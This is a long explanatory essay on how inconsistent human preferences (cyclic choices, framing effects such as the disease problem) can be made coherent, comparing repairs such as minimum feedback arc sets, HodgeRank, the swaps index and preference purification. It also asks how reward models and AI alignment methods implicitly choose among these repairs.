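# Many ways to make inconsistent human preferences consistent

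## Incoherent preferences and what it means to repair them

A person's preferences are incoherent when they break a consistency rule from a theory of rational choice. Most people sometimes break such rules. For example, someone may prefer job A to job B, B to C, and C to A, or may choose differently between the same two options when they are worded differently. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have devised many procedures to make such preferences coherent. Here, a repair is any such procedure, and a reconstruction is any coherent set of preferences it can produce. A person's incoherent preferences usually have several possible reconstructions, which can lead to different recommendations about what to do.

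### Preferences, axioms and utility

A preference relation records which options a person ranks above, below or level with which others. Logicians usually build it from one basic comparison, "at least as good as". A person prefers A to B if she finds A at least as good as B but does not find B at least as good as A. She is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other. If neither comparison holds, the two options are incomparable for her, meaning that she does not rank them at all, even as level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct.

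Completeness rules out gaps of this kind by requiring that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C, and that if she is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, she is also indifferent between A and C. Ordinary indifference can violate this second condition. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with a single grain more than the last. A drinker who dislikes sweet coffee cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth. A person has a cycle when her strict preferences form a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

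Whether preferences are coherent depends on which conditions they are required to meet. The best-known conditions are four axioms for preferences over lotteries, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. A lottery here is any set of outcomes, each with a probability.

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
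2. Transitivity: if she finds a first lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third.
3. Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
4. Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever she gets when the chance does not come off, so long as it is the same in both gambles.

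Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if she assigned a number, called a utility, to every outcome and always took the lottery with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

These numbers represent more than the order of a person's preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker faces a 60 per cent chance of rain. She would most like to stay dry without carrying an umbrella, then to stay dry with one, and would least like to get wet. If those outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it has 4, so she should leave it at home. A repair that produces a utility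 function therefore has to settle how strongly a person prefers one option to another, as well as which one she prefers.

### Why anyone wants coherence

Part of the appeal is practical, since an economist or a machine with a utility function can compute a number for each option and take the largest. If the preferences form a cycle, no option is best, because each one loses to another. The philosopher Donald Davidson went further in 1976 and argued that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", much as it is part of the meaning of "longer than". On his view, a cycle casts doubt on whether the person has preferences among the three options at all.

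The most famous argument is the money pump, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with the story of an academic in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gains prestige for slightly less pay. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the title. The dean, who knows this, charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

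As it stands the story is weak, because a candidate who knows all the dean's offers in advance can avoid the loss. She foresees that she would accept the third swap, so the second swap would lead back to A minus some money. She prefers C to that, so she stops after the first swap. Gustafsson answers with a different sequence, the "upfront" money pump, which works against people who look ahead. The dean first offers to close the matter at once if she pays $20 to keep A. If she refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A, and if she refuses again, he will offer C. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus $20. She prefers A minus $20, so she pays, even though she could keep A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

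Because her first choice is sensible given what she expects of herself, Gustafsson puts the fault in the structure of her preferences. The argument assumes that the options can be combined with money and that, however much she has already paid, each swap is worth some sum to her. It also needs a limit on how finely she may describe the outcomes. She might think "A minus $20, when I could have kept A for free" is worse than "A minus $20", or she might enjoy haggling with deans. Gustafsson replies that if every such redescription were allowed, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. AI Impacts similarly notes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) that for any history of a machine's behaviour, some utility function rates that history above all others. To set the limit, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires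 indifference between them. That seems reasonable, but it means that even diagnosing incoherence depends on a judgment about which differences a person may care about.

Suppose the diagnosis stands. At least one of the candidate's three preferences has to go, and nothing in the money pump picks out which.

### Grace's challenge

Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts page, has asked whether the money pump gives an incoherent agent any reason to reform. In *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?* she points out that the pump's victim loses her money through trades she counts as improvements, and asks why she should act on the loss and ignore the improvements. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. She can sell an apple for $2, buy one back for $1, and end with an apple and a dollar, having made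 only trades she was content with. An apple is therefore worth the same to her as an apple and a dollar, and repeating this reasoning makes every combination of apples and dollars equally good to her. Grace argues that from this position one can equally well conclude that it would be better to become more coherent or that it would be better to become less so. She allows that the problem might be confined to one part of a person's preferences, and notes that real people, who are slightly incoherent, do not regard everything as equally good.

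The best reply in the discussion beneath Grace's post starts from the fact that people care how things turn out. After three swaps, the candidate can see that she has the same job she started with and $60 less. This is worse in one respect and better in none, unless she likes swapping for its own sake. She can then form the habit of noticing when two of her preferences work against each other, which will help her better satisfy all her preferences about outcomes.

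This reply seems right, and there is a further reason to accept it. Grace can treat the loss as equivalent to three improvements only by chaining the swaps together and drawing a conclusion about the first and last options. This assumes transitivity, the condition that the candidate's preferences violate. The candidate would plainly prefer A to A minus $60 if asked to compare them directly, so she has a reason to stop trading in a circle. But she can stop by refusing any one of the three swaps, and the reply doesn't settle which one she should refuse.

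Others point to outside pressure to become coherent. One participant in the same discussion argues that creatures that oscillate endlessly waste energy and lose out to those that do not, and the essay *Agency and Coherence* adds that coherent agents will seek out incoherent ones to exploit. According to AI Impacts, the risk of loss changes an agent only if the agent can detect its incoherence, stands to lose enough to bother, takes the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. AI Impacts also finds it plausible that an agent that does change will end up with preferences close to its original ones. Its example is a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones and ends up valuing a red ball at exactly twelve, though eleven or fourteen would have been just as consistent.

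### Why the matter arises for AI

People mostly live with the cycles in their preferences, but choosing among the possible reconstructions becomes pressing when someone builds a system that has to act on just one. An AI that followed every stated wish would act on its user's errors, so some proposals would have it serve what people would want after their errors, including inconsistencies, were corrected. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition."

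The standard way of training language models also repairs inconsistent preferences, though less visibly. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single number. Ranking answers by these numbers always produces a complete and transitive order, so if the comparisons contain a cycle, the ranking must differ from at least one of them.

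Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. They drew these from work published from 2016 to 2024 that cites four influential papers on training models with human feedback, and discarded any that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Of the remaining papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described "values", 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Only about one in ten identified the people whose values were at stake.

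The 79 per cent is a rough estimate. Two readers scored each paper, and they agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines value, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22. They agreed more often on preferences and on utility maximisation, at around 85 per cent, but the sample biases those results. Papers that cite work on human feedback will tend to use human feedback, and Smart and colleagues concede that utility maximisation is built into the method. Despite these doubts, a body of influential work does take preferences as its input and maximise a utility function. This requires coherent preferences, so when they are incoherent, some step in the procedure makes them coherent.

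### When a repair is neutral

When an AI removes inconsistencies from a person's preferences, the repair is neutral only if her own preferences determine the result. These include her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her preferences or about how to combine them, such as a settled wish never to let salary outweigh rank. If more than one reconstruction fits all of these, the AI makes a value choice on her behalf, using a criterion that isn't hers, such as a designer's theory of rationality or a software default.

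The candidate with three contracts could be either kind of case. Suppose she preferred C to A only because she wrongly believed that the assistant professorship came with a free house. Once she learns the truth, she prefers A to C for her own reasons. That one change removes the cycle, and whoever told her has not chosen anything for her. Now suppose she has all the facts, and the cycle arises because small gaps in pay matter little to her and large ones matter a great deal. None of her three preferences rests on a factual mistake. Unless she has a view about which preference should change, any repair relies on a view that isn't hers.

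The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction among gaps in a preference relation. Some gaps have exactly one resolution, which the person can discover by observation, introspection or inference. Others have several, and it is undetermined which she would reach. Others have none, because she cannot compare the competing advantages. The same distinction applies to contradictions, though it is often hard to tell from outside whether a person who reflects on her preferences is discovering an answer or making one up. If her answer changes with the order of the questions, she may be making it up.

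The test applies to one person at a time. A group can have cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are coherent. Suppose one voter ranks A over B over C, a second ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Majorities of two to one then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but no voter has made an error for a repair to correct. Any method of merging the three rankings needs a rule for how much each voter's wishes count, and the voters' separate preferences do not contain one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general difficulty by noting that no preferences span Alice and Bob, so a utility of 10 for Alice has no fixed equivalent in Bob's utility. An incoherent individual, by contrast, might hold further preferences that settle her own case. When developers pool comparisons from many people and find a cycle, it may come from incoherence within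 individuals or disagreement among them, and developers cannot tell which from the majority totals alone.

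## A cycle among three options and the ways to break it

A cycle is hard to prove because people do not choose the same way every time. Someone who takes A over B, B over C and C over A may have wavered on one of the three choices. Before 1969, experimenters who looked for cycles had found none that were clearly more than wavering. The psychologist Amos Tversky thought they needed a theory to predict where cycles would appear, and that they needed to ask the same people the same few questions many times.

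### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, started from a shortcut that seems sensible. An employer cares more about intelligence than experience, but she knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two candidates' IQs differ by three points or less, she chooses the more experienced one. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience, respectively. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because each pair differs by only three points. But the first and third differ by six points, so she prefers the third to the first.

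To see whether people really choose like this, Tversky built five gambles in which the prize fell as the chance of winning rose.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave a gamble's prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. A 25-cent difference in prize was easy to read, but a difference of one twenty-fourth in the chance of winning took up just 15 degrees of the circle. Tversky expected some people to ignore the chance of winning when comparing neighbouring gambles but to notice it when comparing a with e.

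He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, knowing that they would play one of their choices in each session for real money. For six of the eight, the majority choices contained a cycle, and for five of those six the departure from transitivity was significant at the 5 per cent level. The first student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent.

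These figures do not show how common cycles are, because Tversky chose both the people and the gambles to produce cycles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles. When he widened the gaps between the odds, 6 did, and when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes, 8 did.

One of the eight described the shortcut almost exactly when Tversky interviewed him, but did not think it would lead him in a circle. In a second experiment, on choosing college applicants, a student who saw his own cycles said he must have made a mistake, but after Tversky explained the shortcut, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices". Tversky doubted that the behaviour was irrational. Weighing every feature of every option is hard work, and a shortcut that usually comes close to a person's "true preference" may be worth an occasional cycle, especially when few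 situations are designed to exploit it. His example of one that is involves a car buyer who starts with the basic model at $2,089 and accepts one small extra after another until the price reaches $2,593. By then he would rather have the basic model.

### Cycles or changes of mind

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that Tversky and many later researchers had confused cycles with changes of mind. Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if she took it more than half the time. But if her ranking changes between occasions, her majority choices can form a cycle even though she follows a transitive ranking each time.

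In their example, a student meets his adviser three times a week, and the adviser picks the place. She picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. She always picks whichever is closest to where she is teaching that day. She teaches near a different one each day, so she has three rankings, all of them transitive. The cycle appears only when the three days are added together, as it did in the majorities of the three voters in the earlier example.

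Such changes of mind can produce a cycle only up to a certain strength. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a loop, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200, however often the person switches rankings. The adviser's add up to exactly 200. Regenwetter and his co-authors compare her with a colleague who takes A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. No mixture of rankings could produce his choices, because his percentages around the loop are 90, 90 and 30, which add up to 210. Yet he looks more consistent than the adviser, because his majority choices form a ranking.

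Regenwetter and colleagues applied this limit to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies, and found violations about as often as chance alone would produce them. For example, Tversky's first student chose a over c 14 times out of 20, c over e 12 times and e over a 17 times. That makes 43 choices around the loop. A mixture of rankings allows at most 40 on average, but chance could easily produce the three extra.

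Birnbaum (2011) questioned this way of testing in a published comment, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. The comment contrasted this method with another approach and noted that this method assumes people draw a ranking at random each time they choose. That is a strong assumption about a student who answers 80 questions in 45 minutes. *Risky decision making* also describes the older evidence for cycles as not decisive, because transitive models could explain it too.

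Newer evidence points the other way. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox in which "more likely to pay the higher prize" is not transitive. For example, suppose one lottery pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, a second $1, $6 or $8, and a third $3, $5 or $7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. Someone who always takes the likelier winner therefore has cyclic preferences and can give a reason for them. With lotteries based on this paradox, cycles could be the most common pattern of choice, even after Butler and Pogrebna considered explanations based on transitive but variable preferences.

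Some people probably have stable cycles over specially built options, but nobody has settled how common such cycles are elsewhere. Whether a cycle is stable affects how to repair it. If the adviser's assistant replaced her choices with one fixed ranking, it would send her to the wrong building on most days. The assistant should instead find out what day it is, but a stable cycle has no hidden fact of this kind to discover.

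### Three options and six rankings

A smaller example makes it easier to compare repairs. Suppose a person chooses many times between each pair of three options. She picks A over B 80 per cent of the time, B over C 65 per cent of the time, and C over A 60 per cent of the time. These percentages add up to 205, and changes of mind alone can explain a total of at most 200. With only 20 questions per pair, though, the excess would be a single choice.

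The three options can be ranked in six ways. The table shows which majority preferences each ranking reverses, and how many individual choices it overrides if she has faced each pair 100 times.

| Ranking | Majority preferences reversed | Choices overridden out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 115 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 125 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 145 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 155 |
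| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 175 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 185 |

Three of the rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each reverse just one preference. If "change as little as possible" means reversing as few preferences as possible, these three are equally good, but each puts a different option first. One way to choose among them is to drop the weakest preference, C over A at 60 per cent, which gives A-B-C.

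Another method, HodgeRank, gives a ranking that is not among the three. Jiang and colleagues developed it to combine ratings from many people. It starts from margins, which here are the amounts by which each percentage exceeds one half: 0.30 for A over B, 0.15 for B over C and 0.10 for C over A. It then gives each option a score, chosen so that the differences between scores fit the margins as closely as possible, as measured by the sum of the squared errors. When every pair has a margin, an option's score is the total of its margins, counting losses as negative, divided by the number of options:

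- A: (0.30 − 0.10) / 3 = 0.067
- B: (0.15 − 0.30) / 3 = −0.050
- C: (0.10 − 0.15) / 3 = −0.017

The ranking is A-C-B, which reverses two of her three majority preferences. This happens because differences between scores must add up to zero around any loop, while her margins add up to 0.55. Least squares corrects this by subtracting a third of the total, 0.183, from each margin. A over B shrinks from 0.30 to 0.117 but stays positive. B over C falls from 0.15 to −0.033 and C over A from 0.10 to −0.083, so both reverse.

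There is a case for this result, since over all her choices A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, C wins 47.5 per cent and B wins 42.5 per cent. B comes last because it loses so heavily to A. But if A became unavailable, an assistant that relied on the HodgeRank scores would give her C, although she takes B over C in 65 per cent of direct choices. An assistant that had dropped the weakest preference would give her B.

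HodgeRank also treats the percentages as measures of how much she prefers one option to another, but they may not measure that. Almost everyone would take $20 over $19 every time, though the difference is only a dollar. The same people might split evenly between two careers leading to very different lives. How often someone picks an option depends partly on how easy the comparison is. If the percentages show only which option she prefers in each pair, each preference should count as 1, whatever its margin. HodgeRank then gives all three options a score of zero, so they tie.

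### The fewest changes

With more than three options, the smallest repair takes more work to find. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, by the forum writer niplav, gives a general method. Each option is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another when the person prefers the first option to the second. If she is indifferent between two options, arrows run both ways. If she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent, there is no arrow. The preferences are consistent when exactly one arrow joins every pair and no arrows form a loop, which makes the drawing a complete ranking. The smallest repair adds or removes as few arrows as possible to reach such a ranking. Reversing an arrow counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

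niplav proves that one can do this in two steps. The first is to remove the smallest set of arrows that leaves no loops, which mathematicians call a minimum feedback arc set. The second is to fill in the missing arrows in any way that creates no new loop. If she already has a strict preference between every pair, the task is the same as Slater's problem, an old puzzle about finding the ranking that agrees with as many pairwise results as possible.

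Slater's problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Repairing preferences in general is at least as hard, because a fast method for it would also solve Slater's problem. The simplest approach is to try every ranking, but there are 3.6 million rankings of 10 options and over two billion billion rankings of 20. If a program stops before it finishes searching, its answer may depend on where it started. HodgeRank is much quicker, since its running time grows only with the cube of the number of options. It sometimes gives two options the same score, and niplav chose how to handle these ties partly to keep the computation fast.

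Even with unlimited time, a computer would often find several equally small repairs. If a person has no preferences among n options, all n! rankings are equally small repairs, which makes 120 for five options. To see how this number varies, niplav generated every possible drawing with up to five options and counted the smallest repairs of each.

| Options | Average number of smallest repairs | Share with only one |
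|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.625 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 4.91 | 16.4% |
| 5 | 9.43 | 9.9% |

Random samples with six and seven options gave averages of about 18 and 36 smallest repairs. Real people's preferences are probably less ambiguous than this, because the averages give equal weight to every drawing, including those with most arrows missing, and missing arrows cause much of the ambiguity. With three options and a strict preference between every pair, only eight drawings are possible. Six are already consistent and count as one each, and two are cycles with three smallest repairs each, so the average is 1.5.

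The number of cycles is a poor guide to the number of smallest repairs. Regenwetter and colleagues describe two people who each prefer larger numbers to smaller ones among the whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. The first person prefers 0 to 2, which creates a single three-way cycle. The second prefers 0 to 101, which creates 100 three-way cycles, one for each number in between. The second person seems far less consistent, but all her cycles include her preference for 0 over 101, so she has only one smallest repair, while the first person has three.

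### When the smallest repair reverses a consistent preference

niplav shows that the smallest repair to a person's preferences can change a part that was already consistent. Suppose a woman prefers d to c, c to both a and b, and both a and b to d, and has no preference between a and b. Her preference for d over c is consistent by itself, but it is part of two cycles, one through a and one through b. The smallest repair reverses that preference and ranks a and b in either order, which takes three changes because the reversal counts as two. Both resulting rankings put c first and d last.

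The defence of this repair, that two chains of preferences should outweigh one, depends on counting every arrow equally. But she may have spent months deciding between d and c, and a few seconds on each of the other comparisons. The drawing doesn't record this, so the repair would discard the one preference she had thought about carefully.

Such reversals are rare when there are few options. niplav counted how often repairs preserve consistent parts of the preferences that would become inconsistent if any other option were added. On average, such a part survived in about 97 per cent of the smallest repairs with five options and about 93 per cent with seven. HodgeRank, with every arrow given the same weight, preserved about 93 per cent of these parts with five options but only 70 per cent with ten.

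Keeping several rankings, so that each consistent part is preserved by at least one of them, doesn't avoid the problem either, because the list can become very long. Take ten separate three-way cycles, with every option in one cycle preferred to every option in the next. A consistent part can contain one arrow from each cycle, which allows 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. A single ranking can preserve at most two arrows from each cycle, so it covers at most 2^10, or 1,024, of these combinations. Covering them all takes at least 58 rankings, and the number grows exponentially as cycles are added.

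If all of a person's options fall into two groups, and she prefers every option in the first group to every option in the second, the smallest repair always keeps the first group above the second. For example, suppose she is choosing between three restaurants and staying at home. If her preferences among the restaurants form a cycle, but she prefers all of them to staying at home, the smallest repair will still rank every restaurant above staying at home. Both methods also leave preferences that are already consistent unchanged.

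### Counting choices with the swaps index

Economists usually start from records of what people chose, often from more than two options at a time. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) proposed the swaps index for such records. For each choice, the index counts the available options that a given ranking places above the one the person took. The best ranking has the smallest total. If someone's other choices all fit a ranking of ten options but she once takes the worst of the ten, that choice adds nine swaps. Taking the second best would add one. An older measure, by Houtman and Maks, counts how many choices must be removed to make the rest consistent, so it treats both lapses as equally serious.

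When every choice is between two options, the number of swaps is the number of choices that the ranking overrides. In the example with A, B and C, the swaps index selects A-B-C, which overrides 115 choices. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the index selects a single ranking for all but a vanishingly small share of possible records. This is an advantage over counting arrows, but the extra precision comes from how often each choice appears in the record.

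That can depend on how often the questioner offers each pair. Suppose the person faces the choice between A and C 200 times instead of 100, and still takes C 60 per cent of the time. A-B-C now overrides 175 choices and C-A-B overrides 165, so the index selects C-A-B, and her best option changes from A to C even though she has not changed her mind. Giving each pair equal weight would prevent this, but that would be a further decision about how to measure.

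Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that the index recovers a person's true preferences under a wide range of models in which people make mistakes. *The swaps index for consumer choice* (Lu and Netzer, 2023) extends the index to ordinary consumer spending. These results are useful when a person has a true ranking to recover, but less so when her choices form a stable cycle. If she had a true ranking and took the better option of each pair more than half the time, then with enough questions her majority choices would match that ranking and no cycle would remain.

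Other economists' methods can give the opposite answer from the same record. In one of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, a person takes x over y or y over z in most of the observations. On a few occasions she takes y when all three are available, or takes z over x. The swaps index treats these rare choices as lapses and ranks the options x, y, z. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks one option above another only if the person never takes the second when the first is available. She never takes x when z is available, so their rule places z above x. The transitive core, a more cautious method, places y above x.

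### Is the smallest change neutral?

The argument for changing preferences as little as possible is that this respects what people have expressed. It would make little sense to remove a cycle by declaring someone indifferent to everything, and a repair that overrides fewer of her preferences seems to impose less on her. But which repair changes the least depends on how change is measured. In the 80/65/60 example, counting reversed preferences gives a three-way tie, counting overridden choices gives A-B-C, and minimising squared errors gives A-C-B. A game-theoretic method proposed for language models produces probabilities instead of a ranking, and C's is the largest.

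In an earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav acknowledges that the right repair depends on the measure, and asks whether adding a preference is a bigger change than removing one. The answer makes no difference if the repair must end in a complete ranking, because every complete ranking of the same options has the same number of arrows. It matters a great deal if the repaired preferences may contain gaps or ties. Turning a three-way cycle into a ranking requires removing one arrow and adding another. If adding an arrow counts as a bigger change than removing one, the smallest repair is to remove two arrows, which leaves one option unranked against the other two. If removing an arrow counts for more than twice as much as adding one, the smallest repair is to add three arrows, which makes all the options tied. The same cycle can therefore become a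 gap, a ranking or a tie, depending on weights for adding and removing arrows that the person with the preferences didn't set.

The choices of the first student in Tversky's experiment show how much these methods can disagree on real data. In his majority choices, each of the five gambles beats two others and loses to two others. Five repairs tie for changing the fewest arrows, and each puts a different gamble first. The swaps index rarely ties, but it does here. The rankings a-b-c-d-e and e-a-b-c-d each override 76 of his 200 choices, so gamble e is either the worst or the best. HodgeRank, applied to his margins, puts b first.

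None of these methods uses information about why the student chose as he did. One reader of niplav's draft did not think simplicity was enough, and commented that repairs should eventually take account of people's meta-preferences. Suppose the student cares most about his chances of winning, and took the larger prize between neighbouring gambles only because he could not see a 15-degree difference on a disc. He would then presumably want the ranking e-d-c-b-a, which follows the odds. That ranking overrides 124 of his 200 choices, and no other ranking of the five gambles overrides more.

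## Choices that change with the wording

A cycle needs at least three options, but two are enough for a contradiction if a person's choice between them changes with the wording. Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981.

### The disease problem

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 people read that Programme A would save 200 people, while Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 per cent chose A. Another group of 155 read about the same two programmes, described by the number of deaths. Under Programme C, 400 people would die, while under Programme D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all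 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose C.

If 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die, so A and C are the same programme. B and D are also the same. The safe programme and the gamble each save 200 people on average. The wording is a frame, meaning a feature of how options are presented that changes what people choose without changing the options themselves.

Different people read the two versions, so the experiment did not show that any one person was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people in them would have changed their choice with the wording. Only 22 per cent took C, so at most 22 per cent would have chosen the safe programme in both versions. That leaves at least 50 of the 72 per cent who took A, who would have chosen the safe programme when reading about lives saved and the gamble when reading about deaths.

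Some people who switched may have had a good reason. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, A is better than C, so choosing A but not C is consistent. The problem is harder if the reader takes the numbers as exact and still switches.

### Four repairs

Suppose a woman does this. There are at least four ways to make her preferences coherent.

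| Repair | What she then prefers | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the "lives saved" answer | The safe programme | Her choice of the gamble when she read about deaths |
| Trust the "deaths" answer | The gamble | Her choice of the safe programme when she read about lives saved |
| Call her indifferent | Neither | Both preferences, though either choice remains acceptable |
| Count the wording as relevant | The safe programme under one wording and the gamble under the other | The judgment that both wordings describe the same options |

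The first three repairs differ only in the utility they assign to saving exactly 200 people. Let the utility be 0 if nobody survives and 1 if all 600 do, so that the gamble has an expected utility of one-third. If saving 200 has a utility above one-third, she should choose the safe programme, and if it is below one-third, she should choose the gamble. If it is exactly one-third, she is indifferent. All three repairs satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so requiring coherence gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

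Calling her indifferent is a strong claim, though it may look like a fair compromise. If the safe programme saved 201 people instead of 200, an indifferent person would choose it under both wordings, so someone who would still gamble after reading that 399 people will die is not indifferent.

Counting the wording as relevant keeps both of her choices, but it gives whoever writes the question control over the answer. An official who wants her to support the gamble only has to describe the options in terms of deaths. An assistant that has to choose for her while she is asleep would also have no way to decide, because she hasn't been shown any wording.

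The swaps index, which counts her choices, again depends on how often the questioner uses each wording, so it doesn't settle which programme she prefers either. If she answers in the same proportions as the two groups, the index selects the gamble when she sees both wordings equally often, but the safe programme when she sees the "lives saved" wording twice as often as the other.

She may also have a meta-preference that wording should not affect decisions about people's lives. This meta-preference would rule out the fourth repair for a reason of her own, but the first three repairs all satisfy it.

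### Preference purification

Many economists treat choices like these as mistakes. They try to work out what a person would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly, and they use that preference to judge what is good for her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends doing this, calls it preference purification. The approach is common in behavioural welfare economics, the field that tries to measure how well off people are when their choices break the usual rules of rationality.

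The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made the approach popular with the example of a cafeteria. Customers tend to take the most prominently displayed food. The director cannot give them what they would choose on their own, because that depends on how she arranges the counter. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should arrange it to make customers better off by their own judgment, by which they mean steering them away from choices they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

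Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that this advice assumes that customers who had all these advantages would choose the same food wherever it stood on the counter. Sunstein and Thaler never defend this assumption. If the customers' choices would still vary with the display, the director's standard varies too, and she cannot use it to choose a display.

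In some cases, purification seems harmless. Energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and customers confused by complicated tariffs often fail to find the cheapest. Helping them pay less corrects a mistake, because prices give an objective ranking and nearly everyone prefers to pay less for the same thing. The mistake is harder to identify in an experiment where Kahneman and two colleagues offered students coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had first received the mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but this does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The disease problem has the same difficulty, because there is no objective ranking of the two programmes to show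 which wording misled people.

Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose a more mathematical version of purification. They consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor first fits prospect theory, which describes how people depart from expected utility, to those answers. The theory has one setting for how a person distorts probabilities and another for how much more heavily she weighs losses than gains. The doctor then replaces both settings with the values that expected utility theory requires and uses the corrected model to choose for the patient.

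Infante and colleagues test this method on the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences break the independence axiom. In prospect theory, the difference between 99 and 100 per cent counts for more than the difference between 10 and 11 per cent, and the doctor's method would correct this as if it were an error about probability. But the people who answer these questions have just read the probabilities and could repeat them correctly. Choosing as if they had false beliefs does not show that they have any. Likewise, people can switch their choice in the disease problem without misjudging a one-third chance.

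### A rational agent inside a shell

According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a human being as if she were a rational agent with coherent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences through inattention, poor memory and weak will. Purification tries to recover the inner agent's preferences, but nobody has described that agent's psychology. Kahneman made a similar point in 1996, when he argued that rational choices need a psychological explanation just as much as irrational ones do.

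Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Infante and colleagues doubt that the slow kind is the inner agent with coherent preferences, because automatic thinking evolved first and deliberate thinking came later to support it. A process that evolved to help with difficult problems might not be able to rank every option by itself.

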